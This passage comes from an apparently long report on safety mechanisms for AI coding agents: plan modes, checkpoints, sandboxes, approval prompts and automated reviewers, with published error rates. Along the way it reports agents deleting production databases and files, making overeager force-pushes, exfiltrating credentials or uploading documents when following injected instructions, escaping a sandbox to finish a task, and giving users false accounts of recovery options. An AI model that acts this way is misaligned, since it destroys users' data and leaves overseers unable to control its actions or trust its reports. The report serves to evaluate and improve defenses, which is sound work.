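| Codex | Not established for Plan mode | Read-only sandbox, a separate setting | Plan mode used without that setting |
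| Replit | Changes to code and data, according to Replit | Not established | Planning by plain request |

#### What the 39% figure shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. It used the figures to argue that people approve single commands out of habit and examine other requests more closely.

Users don't simply approve whatever the agent proposes, as the 39% rejection rate shows. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task in ordinary language and appears once, before work starts. But the rate doesn't measure safety, because users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing "keep planning" and saying what to change, so it includes people who wanted a different design. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. In its experiment with paid testers,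 the dangerous commands appeared only in permission prompts, so there is no comparable result for plans.

The comparison also depends on whether one uses rejection rates or total rejections. In a hypothetical session with one plan and 40 permission requests, a user would reject 0.39 plans and 1.2 commands on average at Anthropic's rates, so most rejections would still come from permission requests.

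Reviewing a plan would probably not have prevented the best-documented losses, because it is a better way to catch a misunderstood goal than a mistake in carrying it out. Gupta would have seen a sensible plan to move some files, and Tassos M. a sensible plan to clear a cache. The errors came later, in the commands. At PocketOS, the agent improvised the deletion partway through its task, so no earlier plan would have included it.

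Approving a plan can also reduce later supervision. When a plan is ready, the first option in Claude Code is to approve it and switch to auto mode, where available. If the user lets Gemini CLI choose models automatically, it plans with a Pro model built for harder reasoning and then builds with a faster Flash model, so the model that carries out the plan may be more error-prone than the one that wrote it.

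### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint helps only if it includes whatever the agent damaged. Claude Code makes one automatically before each user message. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both with the `/rewind` command. Anthropic says the harness keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. One message can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a rewind may undo good edits along with the bad one.

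Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a larger gap: Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. They miss changes made by shell commands, which agents usually use to delete, move and overwrite whole files. In the permission mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code also runs `rm`, the standard delete command, on most files in the project folder without asking. Rewind may be unable to restore files deleted this way.

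Rewind also misses most edits by subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. Git saves a version of the project with each commit and can restore a committed file however the agent deleted it, but it can't restore uncommitted work.

Codex users can also rely on Git. OpenAI's manual describes tools for reviewing changes before committing them. When Codex runs in the cloud, it works on a clone of the project, so a bad deletion doesn't affect the files on the user's computer. Gemini CLI launched in 2025 with a checkpointing feature that saved project files before the agent edited them, but users had to turn it on.

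Replit saves more because it hosts the whole project. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* lists the contents of a checkpoint as the files, installed packages, settings, conversation and database contents. The agent creates checkpoints automatically when it finishes a feature, reaches another milestone or is about to try to fix a serious problem. Changes made between two checkpoints have no restore point of their own.

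Replit has changed whether a rollback includes the development database, but neither version affects production. According to Replit's instructions in June 2026, a rollback did not change the development database unless the user selected an extra option. By December, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback restored the files, the development database and the agent's memory together.

Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, which lets users restore it to any second of the past seven days. This history is on by default, though users can shorten the period or turn it off, and the more expensive plans allow 28 days. In September 2026 Replit also added daily backups, which paying users have to turn on.

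Separating the databases made live data much harder for the agent to delete, but recovering it now takes an extra step. When Lemkin lost his data, one rollback could restore both his code and his live records because the app had only one database. According to Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, Replit would load the old code with a copy of the database from the same moment, then replace the current database with that copy. Today a rollback would leave a damaged production database as it is, and the user would have to know about the separate restore tool.

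### One session, rolled back

In an invented example, the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes. The agent does three things:

1. It edits three files with its editing tools.
2. It runs a migration on the development database, which merges two price columns into one and deletes the originals.
3. It tests the checkout by calling an outside payment service, and because someone left a live key in the settings, the service charges a real card $40.

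The owner dislikes the result and rolls back to the checkpoint before the request.

Claude Code restores the three files to their old versions but not the database, because the agent ran the migration as a shell command. The old code queries two price columns that no longer exist, so the rollback has broken a working app. To repair it, the owner needs a database backup or a second migration that reverses the first, though the second migration may not recover the original prices. Reverting the files with Git would cause the same problem.

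A rollback on Replit restores the files and the development database together, so the app works again, but it doesn't reverse the charge. It also returns the agent's memory to a point before the charge, so that memory contains no record of the payment. If the owner repeats the request, the agent could charge the card a second time.

AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, describes the same problem in software that restarts a task after a failure. If a payment succeeds but the record of it is lost, a checkpoint cannot guarantee that the customer pays only once. The payment service itself has to recognize the repeated request, usually by an identifier that stays the same across attempts.

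| What the agent changed | Claude Code rewind | Replit project rollback (December 2026) | Git, as with Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three edited files | Restored | Restored | Restored if committed beforehand |
| Development database | Not restored | Restored | Not restored |
| $40 charge | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Conversation or agent's memory | Restored if the user chooses | Restored | Not restored |

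Recovery is harder if the owner has already published. Suppose the new version went live on Replit at 3:00 pm, and the owner notices at 6:00 pm that the migration has ruined the prices in production. A project rollback will not help. The owner can restore the production database to 2:59 pm, but that also erases three hours of real orders, because Replit restores the whole database and not just the damaged table. The owner then has to return the code to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

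Replit lets the owner look through the old data before deciding whether to restore it. This is worth doing because the owner can't undo a restore by moving forward to a later point in time. For a small error, it may be better to copy the old prices by hand and keep the new orders.

### When users rely on the agent's account

Many people learn how these features work by asking the agent, which can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible. Replit tried to fix this by giving the agent access to its documentation, but such errors continued.

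In the forum thread *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent kept treating development and production as if they shared a database, although the user had documented the setup in every way they could think of. The thread mentions the database system that Replit made standard in December 2025, so the agent very likely had access to the documentation by then. The separation still protected the production data, because it works even when the model is wrong about the setup. But the agent had been putting data the user needed in production into the development database. It also suggested that ericgurr remove the development database, which he sensibly thought sounded dangerous.

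Planning modes have the same problem. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, Steve asked Replit's agent whether planning mode was guaranteed not to change any files. The agent answered that it was not, and that the protection came from the user's review, not a technical block. Steve concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use. The agent had also told him that planning was free, but Replit's later documentation says all work in the mode is billable. Prices may have changed in between, but the doubtful answer about billing is a reason to distrust the answer about safety too. Replit could settle the question by publishing what the harness blocks.

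False statements about recovery are particularly harmful because users have limited time to recover their data. On Replit's default setting, lost production data is unrecoverable by the eighth day, and on Railway a deleted volume is recoverable for only 48 hours. The harness is a better source than the model because it can read the state of the backups. Replit's rollback screen lists what will be restored before the user confirms, and its database tool shows how far back the production history goes. A user who has just lost data should check these before asking the agent.

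## Sandboxes and approval prompts

Once a coding agent starts building, approval prompts and sandboxes are the harness's main ways to keep a bad command from doing damage. Vendors use the two together. The sandbox is partly meant to reduce the number of prompts, because people who see too many stop reading them.

### How the Codex sandbox works

A program opens a file or a network connection by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox is a set of rules that makes the kernel reject some of these requests. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a Mac starts each command under Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandboxing system, with a profile of what the command may do.

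On Linux, Codex at first used the kernel features Landlock, to control access to files, and seccomp, to block the requests that open network connections (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). In March 2026 OpenAI replaced Landlock as the default with bubblewrap, according to the change history of its *codex-linux-sandbox*. Bubblewrap gives each command its own restricted view of the file system. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) called experimental but its system card of February 2026 no longer did.

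The default limits are much the same on all three systems. A command can write only to the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders) and has no network access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, any program the command starts inherits these limits. If the agent runs a test script that would delete the user's photos outside the workspace, the deletion fails, even though the model never wrote a command to delete anything.

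The agent can still delete files inside the workspace. Codex makes one exception for the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history. Commands can read that folder but not change it, so a careless command can destroy the current files but not the committed versions. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

A sandbox like this would probably not have saved Gupta's files, but it would probably have saved most of Tassos M.'s drive, because the agent there was deleting far outside any project folder.

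### Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, using Seatbelt and bubblewrap. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to regain network access.

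But Anthropic leaves this sandbox off by default, and it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead, and the helper programs that connect Claude Code to other services run with the user's full access. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. If it can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

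Gemini CLI's sandbox is also off by default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. Users who turn it on can choose Seatbelt, one of several kinds of container, or a Windows version. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default Mac profile that restricts writing to the project but leaves the network open. This profile would keep the agent from changing the user's other files, but it would not protect a database on a remote server.

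Gemini CLI turns its sandbox on by default when a user starts it with the `--yolo` option. In Codex, the option with the same name removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. A developer who switches between the two could easily miss this difference.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Default network access in the sandbox | Native Windows | With `--yolo` or full-access mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
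| Codex | On | None | Yes | No sandbox |
| Claude Code | Off | Asks about each new domain | No | Sandbox if turned on, but a blocked command can run again outside it without a prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Open in the default Mac profile | Yes | Sandbox on by default |

Fewer people use Gemini CLI than in 2025. Google stopped serving it to individual users on June 18, 2026, and offered them a command-line version of Antigravity instead, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Business customers have a different timetable.

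### One command, from rule to result

Suppose a Claude Code user has turned on the sandbox and set it to run sandboxed commands without asking. The user wants a chart on a web page. The model makes a tool call to run `npm install chart.js`, which downloads a charting library from the internet.

1. **Rules.** The harness compares the command with the user's permission rules. Anthropic explains that it checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Here nothing matches.
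2. **Sandbox.** The harness starts the command without a prompt, because the operating system will confine it. The command can write to the project folder.
3. **Prompt.** The command tries to contact the server that hosts the library. The user has never allowed this domain, so the harness asks.
4. **Result.** If the user agrees, the download finishes inside the sandbox and the model receives the output. If the user refuses, the connection fails and the harness tells the model which domain it blocked.

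When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may request to run it outside. In manual permission mode, the user then sees another prompt, with "unsandboxed" in its title. If the user approves, the command and any code the library runs during installation can access everything the user can.

A user might already have an allow rule for all `npm` commands, written to see fewer prompts. That rule also approves the retry, so the command can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. To prevent this, the user can turn off unsandboxed retries or add a rule that always requires a prompt for them.

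Approval also grants different access in different products. Gemini CLI detects that `npm install` needs extra access, lists the folders or network access required, and, if the user approves, grants them for that run only. OpenAI's February 2026 system card describes a broader approval, which lets a command that failed in the sandbox run with full access.

### Why a sandbox can guarantee what training cannot

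Training lowers the chance that a model attempts something harmful, but not to zero. If a well-trained model tries to delete files outside the project in one task out of 100,000, it will make about 100 attempts over ten million tasks. A working sandbox blocks all of them, and would still do so if the model tried ten times as often, because the kernel checks only what a command tries to access.

Anthropic reports that, on an outside benchmark, single prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded in around 5–6% of cases. That is a strong result for training and other model-level defenses, but they don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

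In some failures, the model has almost no sign that anything is wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work. One step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. As far as Claude could tell, the user wanted this done. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have helped, because they apply whoever gives the instruction.

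A sandbox blocks only what its limits forbid. Anthropic learned this with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which could reach only approved domains, including Anthropic's own server. A security report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that server. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the domain was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry a key other than the user's, and it advises treating an approved domain as permission to use everything the domain offers.

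A sandbox with no network access would also have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the database, even though the agent had found a valid token. But a developer who allows Railway's domain so that the agent can deploy an app may also be allowing it to delete volumes, because a filter that checks only the domain lets both requests through.

Software bugs can also break the guarantee, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It reports that the established components it relied on, such as the operating system's isolation features, held up well. The failure in Cowork was in the network filter, which Anthropic had written itself.

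### What the sandbox costs

A sandbox blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. Package installs, calls to outside services and deployments need the network, so they fail until someone grants access. In March 2026 Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability.

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access during tasks. Users told the company that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow access. The agent might, for example, need a package that the user had forgotten to install beforehand. OpenAI now lets users allow internet access for each project, either to a list of sites or without restriction.

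Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Claude Code users can exempt a program such as Docker, which runs software in containers, but an exempted command has the user's full access. If that command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed access beyond it. At that rate, a task with 300 actions would interrupt the user about 22 times. The snapshot is illustrative, and the ratio depends heavily on the project and the settings.

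A sandbox can replace many approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced them by 84%. The figure dates from October 2025, and *Claude Code sandboxing*, an unofficial copy of that month's announcement, attributes it to internal testing. When Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026, it still did not say how many sessions it had measured or what work they involved. A team that deploys all day would presumably see a smaller reduction than one that mostly edits code and runs tests.

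OpenAI's snapshot makes a large reduction in approval prompts plausible but can't confirm the 84%, because it counts all actions, including some that might never have needed a prompt. Neither number measures prevented damage. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so only users who turn it on benefit.

### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share they refused had fallen by more than half.

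A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since the models may have improved and the more impatient users may have left for modes without prompts. Anthropic's paid testers provide better evidence of fatigue, since they refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

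According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python or Node, to run anything. The share with a handwritten rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

An interpreter rule is broader than it looks. Python, for example, can delete folders, contact servers and start other programs, so a user who allows every command beginning with `python` has in effect allowed everything. If Anthropic's 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that was far too broad. If they are shares of rule writers, about half did.

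OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed all commands starting with `python`. One person had set Codex to always allow `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. These users worked at the company that makes Codex, so a lack of technical knowledge is probably not the main explanation.

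Many users go further and turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either tried full-access mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in full-access mode. Some of those sessions probably had the protection of a container, which both Anthropic and OpenAI describe using as the sandbox when an agent runs without prompts. Anthropic does not report how many did.

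### How a stricter setting can protect less

Every extra prompt might catch something dangerous, but it also takes attention from the other prompts and gives the user another reason to turn them all off. Beyond some point, adding prompts could make the user less safe. The invented example below compares a harness that requests approval for every command with one that requests it only for the riskier ones.

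| Invented example | Asks about everything | Asks about less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions that keep prompts on | 75% | 90% |
| Dangerous commands that trigger a prompt in those sessions | 100% | 70% |
| Share of these that the user refuses | 10% | 30% |
| Dangerous commands stopped | 7.5% | 18.9% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. The harness with fewer approval prompts stops more than twice as many dangerous commands, even though it shows no prompt for 30% of all such commands. A sandbox could limit some of the commands it doesn't stop, which would widen the difference.

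The result depends on how strongly people react to stricter prompting. If users refused 10% of dangerous commands under both settings and nobody switched to full-access mode, the stricter harness would stop 10% and the looser one only 7%. So the case against strict prompts relies on evidence that people become less attentive or turn the prompts off.

Reasonable evidence supports both. The paid testers became less attentive as prompts accumulated. Trębacz and colleagues observed that frustrated users switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Gusto, a customer Anthropic quotes, found that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely. But no vendor has published an experiment comparing the damage when similar users receive different numbers of prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic also made these observations while promoting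 automated reviewers as a replacement for prompts, so both had a reason to emphasize the problems with prompts.

The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often without giving the agent much more access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to one more specific folder, which prevents many prompts while adding very little access.

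OpenAI's own setup, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), follows this advice. Its rules let Codex view pull requests (proposed code changes) and inspect servers without asking for approval, but they allow only those specific commands, not everything the program can do. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators have also disabled full-access mode, so employees who get tired of prompts can't turn off all the restrictions.

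An individual developer has no administrator to do this. Claude Code's deny rules are a partial substitute because they apply in every mode, including full access. But a rule matches the text of a command, so one that forbids `rm` won't necessarily stop a Python script that deletes the same files. A sandbox will stop the script if the files are outside the project.

### Review of changes to production

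None of this means people should stop reviewing what agents do. A user who clicks through forty prompts about tests and file searches is in a different position from an engineer who gets one request to change a live database and expects it to matter. The measured approval rates combine all kinds of commands, so we can learn little from them about how well people handle a single important request.

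Anthropic itself makes this exception. In March it conceded that its automated reviewer was arguably a step backward for people who check every action carefully, and that it was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review production changes themselves, in the same article that reported the 97% approval rate.

A sandbox is also least useful in production, because the agent needs real access to do its job. Once it has a password and a route to the database, it can add a column or drop a table over the same connection. Limiting the account's permissions helps, but if the task includes changing the database, someone still has to judge whether each change is right. Amazon relied on this kind of judgment when it required a second engineer's approval after the Kiro incident.

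Approval prompts work only if the reviewer understands the request. Anthropic assumed that Claude Code's users could read shell commands. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic chose fixed limits for it over prompts that require that knowledge. Many people who build apps by describing them in plain language are closer to Cowork's users than to professional programmers. Asking them to approve a database command makes them responsible for a decision they can't really make.

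The harness also has to detect which actions should trigger an approval prompt. Codex always requires approval when an outside tool labels an action as destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer has added the label. PocketOS's agent deleted the database through an ordinary web request, which carries no such label.

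## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A second model can compare a tool call with what the user asked for, even when the call carries no warning label, and it does not tire after fifty prompts as a human approver might. Anthropic released such a reviewer in March 2026 with Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Their published error rates are hard to compare because the two reviewers check different sets of actions.

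### How auto mode checks a tool call

Many tool calls in auto mode never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, the harness immediately runs tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits with version control. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

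Auto mode still applies a user's own allow rules before the review, but it ignores those it recognizes as too broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

The review begins with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter lets the call through, the harness runs it. If the filter flags the call, the same model rereads the text with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding, and the harness runs the call unless this second pass also rejects it. At launch the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

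The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. A short list of exceptions allows actions such as installing packages that the project already lists. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the user authorized the action. Companies can add rules and name the servers they trust. According to Anthropic, the reviewer by default trusts only the working folder and the project's configured remote repositories.

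In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because the agent could wrongly convince the reviewer that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes tool results, where most prompt injections enter a session.

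Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. It did worse on overeager actions when its input included the explanations and results. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 the reviewer had started receiving the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and checking whether the destination of a push was public or private. This information helps it judge the possible damage without relying on the agent's own account.

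Two further checks cover what the reviewer would otherwise miss. A scanner examines tool results before the agent receives them and adds a warning if they appear to contain a prompt injection. The reviewer also checks any task the agent hands to a subagent, because that task replaces the user's message in the subagent's session and everything in it would look authorized.

### What happens after a block

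The session continues after a blocked call. The harness returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A wrong block therefore usually results in one retry.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness returns to prompting the user for approval. If a script is running Claude Code unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

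Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user clearly asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three datasets and reported results for the fast filter alone and for the full review.

| Dataset | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Full review |
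| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass removes most of the wrong blocks, but it also causes more than half of the misses, because it approves some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept these misses. In a session with 300 harmless actions to review, the filter alone would wrongly block about 25, enough to reach the limit of 20 and bring back the approval prompts. The full review would wrongly block about one.

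The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for users who fear losing data, but the least certain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the fast filter, so results on new cases may be worse.

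The 0.4% is more solid, but most blocks could still be wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because each does so little harm.

For the same reason, the number of blocks is poor evidence that the reviewer is preventing harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, sessions with 26 reviewed actions each, all harmless, would produce the same figure.

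### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

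A reviewer can often recognize danger from the command alone, since deleting a production table is risky whoever requests it. To judge whether the user consented, the reviewer has to compare the command with a short request, perhaps typed an hour earlier, that didn't spell out every step. It blocks ordinary work if it interprets the request too narrowly, but if it interprets it too broadly, it can treat "clean up" as permission for almost any deletion. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

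An attentive user has an advantage over an automated reviewer here, because only the user knows what the request meant. An approval prompt lets the user apply that knowledge if they read the prompt.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests with a clear purpose but often an unclear target or scope. One request was to cancel a stale job when other people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 81% of the agent's unsafe actions overall, and 70.3% of those the reviewer checked. The reviewer also blocked nearly a third of the safe actions it checked.

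Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an early version of auto mode, in April 2026. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that auto mode's miss rate varies with the situation. It probably gives much better protection to users who name exact targets than to those who leave the agent to work them out.

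### How Codex's Auto-review works

Auto-review acts later than auto mode's reviewer. Codex's agent works in a sandbox and requests approval only when it needs access beyond the sandbox. When Auto-review is on, that request goes to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the user has turned approval requests off, Auto-review has nothing to check.

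At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it can approve a risky step that the user explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a separate agent does this job because training has optimized the main agent to finish tasks, which puts pressure on it to treat a request for approval as an obstacle.

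In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. More broadly, OpenAI claims that Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and has to find a safer method or ask the user. Repeated refusals end the attempt. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), an outside guide based on OpenAI's documentation, gives the limits as three refusals in a row within one turn, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

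Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic dangerous actions, because real traffic at OpenAI contained too few. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which included irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and changes that weakened security. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data.

The figure fell to 90.2% when the prompt injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still more relevant to a user worried about lost files.

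OpenAI also warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. In its red-teaming, people and AI systems looked for weaknesses and found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have refused. Auto-review is also not meant to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could cause harm inside the sandbox without requesting approval.

### Why the two reviewers cannot be ranked

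Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, so OpenAI's reviewer might seem better. The figures don't support that conclusion.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions in the test | 52 real ones | Synthetic ones |
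| Share of these missed | 17% | 9.7% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |

Synthetic cases may be easier to recognize than real ones. Invented dangerous actions tend to be clearly dangerous, whereas real overeager actions often come with something that looks like permission. Anthropic's reviewer also missed a much smaller share of the company's synthetic cases than of the real ones, although the synthetic cases were data leaks, not overeager actions.

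Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests it received, but only 0.07% of all the actions in the snapshot, because the sandbox handled the others. OpenAI measured the 0.9% on actions that users had approved, but some of those may have been dangerous, so the refusals aren't necessarily mistakes.

The reviewers differ most in what they have to catch. If an agent runs a shell command that deletes a file in the project folder, auto mode can review the command, but under Codex's default settings Auto-review never receives it. Outside the project folder, Codex's sandbox blocks such a deletion unless the agent requests more access. A fair comparison would measure the harm that gets past each product's whole harness.

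Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would have occurred inside its sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They tested auto mode's design with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without any approval. The harness also differed between those two tests, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

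Wu and colleagues then replaced the reviewer inside Claude Code with one that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and examines what changed. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, with the agent, reviewing model and harness unchanged. Some of auto mode's misses therefore seem to come from what the reviewer is given to read, and a more capable reviewing model would not necessarily prevent them.

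### The study of 1,053 testers

For most users, the important comparison is between an automated reviewer and their own attention. Anthropic published a study of this comparison in August 2026. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

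Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the remaining cases.

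| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having these testers check whatever auto mode allowed would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize.

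The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who were careless from the start may also have clicked through faster and so reached more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, which would help separate the two explanations.

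#### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company depends on a database has more reason to read a command that mentions it, and knows which databases matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The net effect is unclear, though it would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would block only 41% of such commands.

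A more serious limit is that the study mostly tested recognition of danger. The researchers inserted the command, so the testers had presumably not asked for anything like it. The study therefore left out the difficult question of whether a vague request covers a risky action, which is where the reviewer is weakest and the user knows the most. The 89% figure doesn't show how auto mode would compare with a person deciding what "clean up the PR" was supposed to include.

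The study also does not report how often commands were wrongly blocked. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March data suggest that auto mode is far from refusing everything, but those data come from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

Anthropic designed the study and published it in the same article that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the result. There is still little independent evidence on how developers approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, which fits Anthropic's finding. But it notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions.

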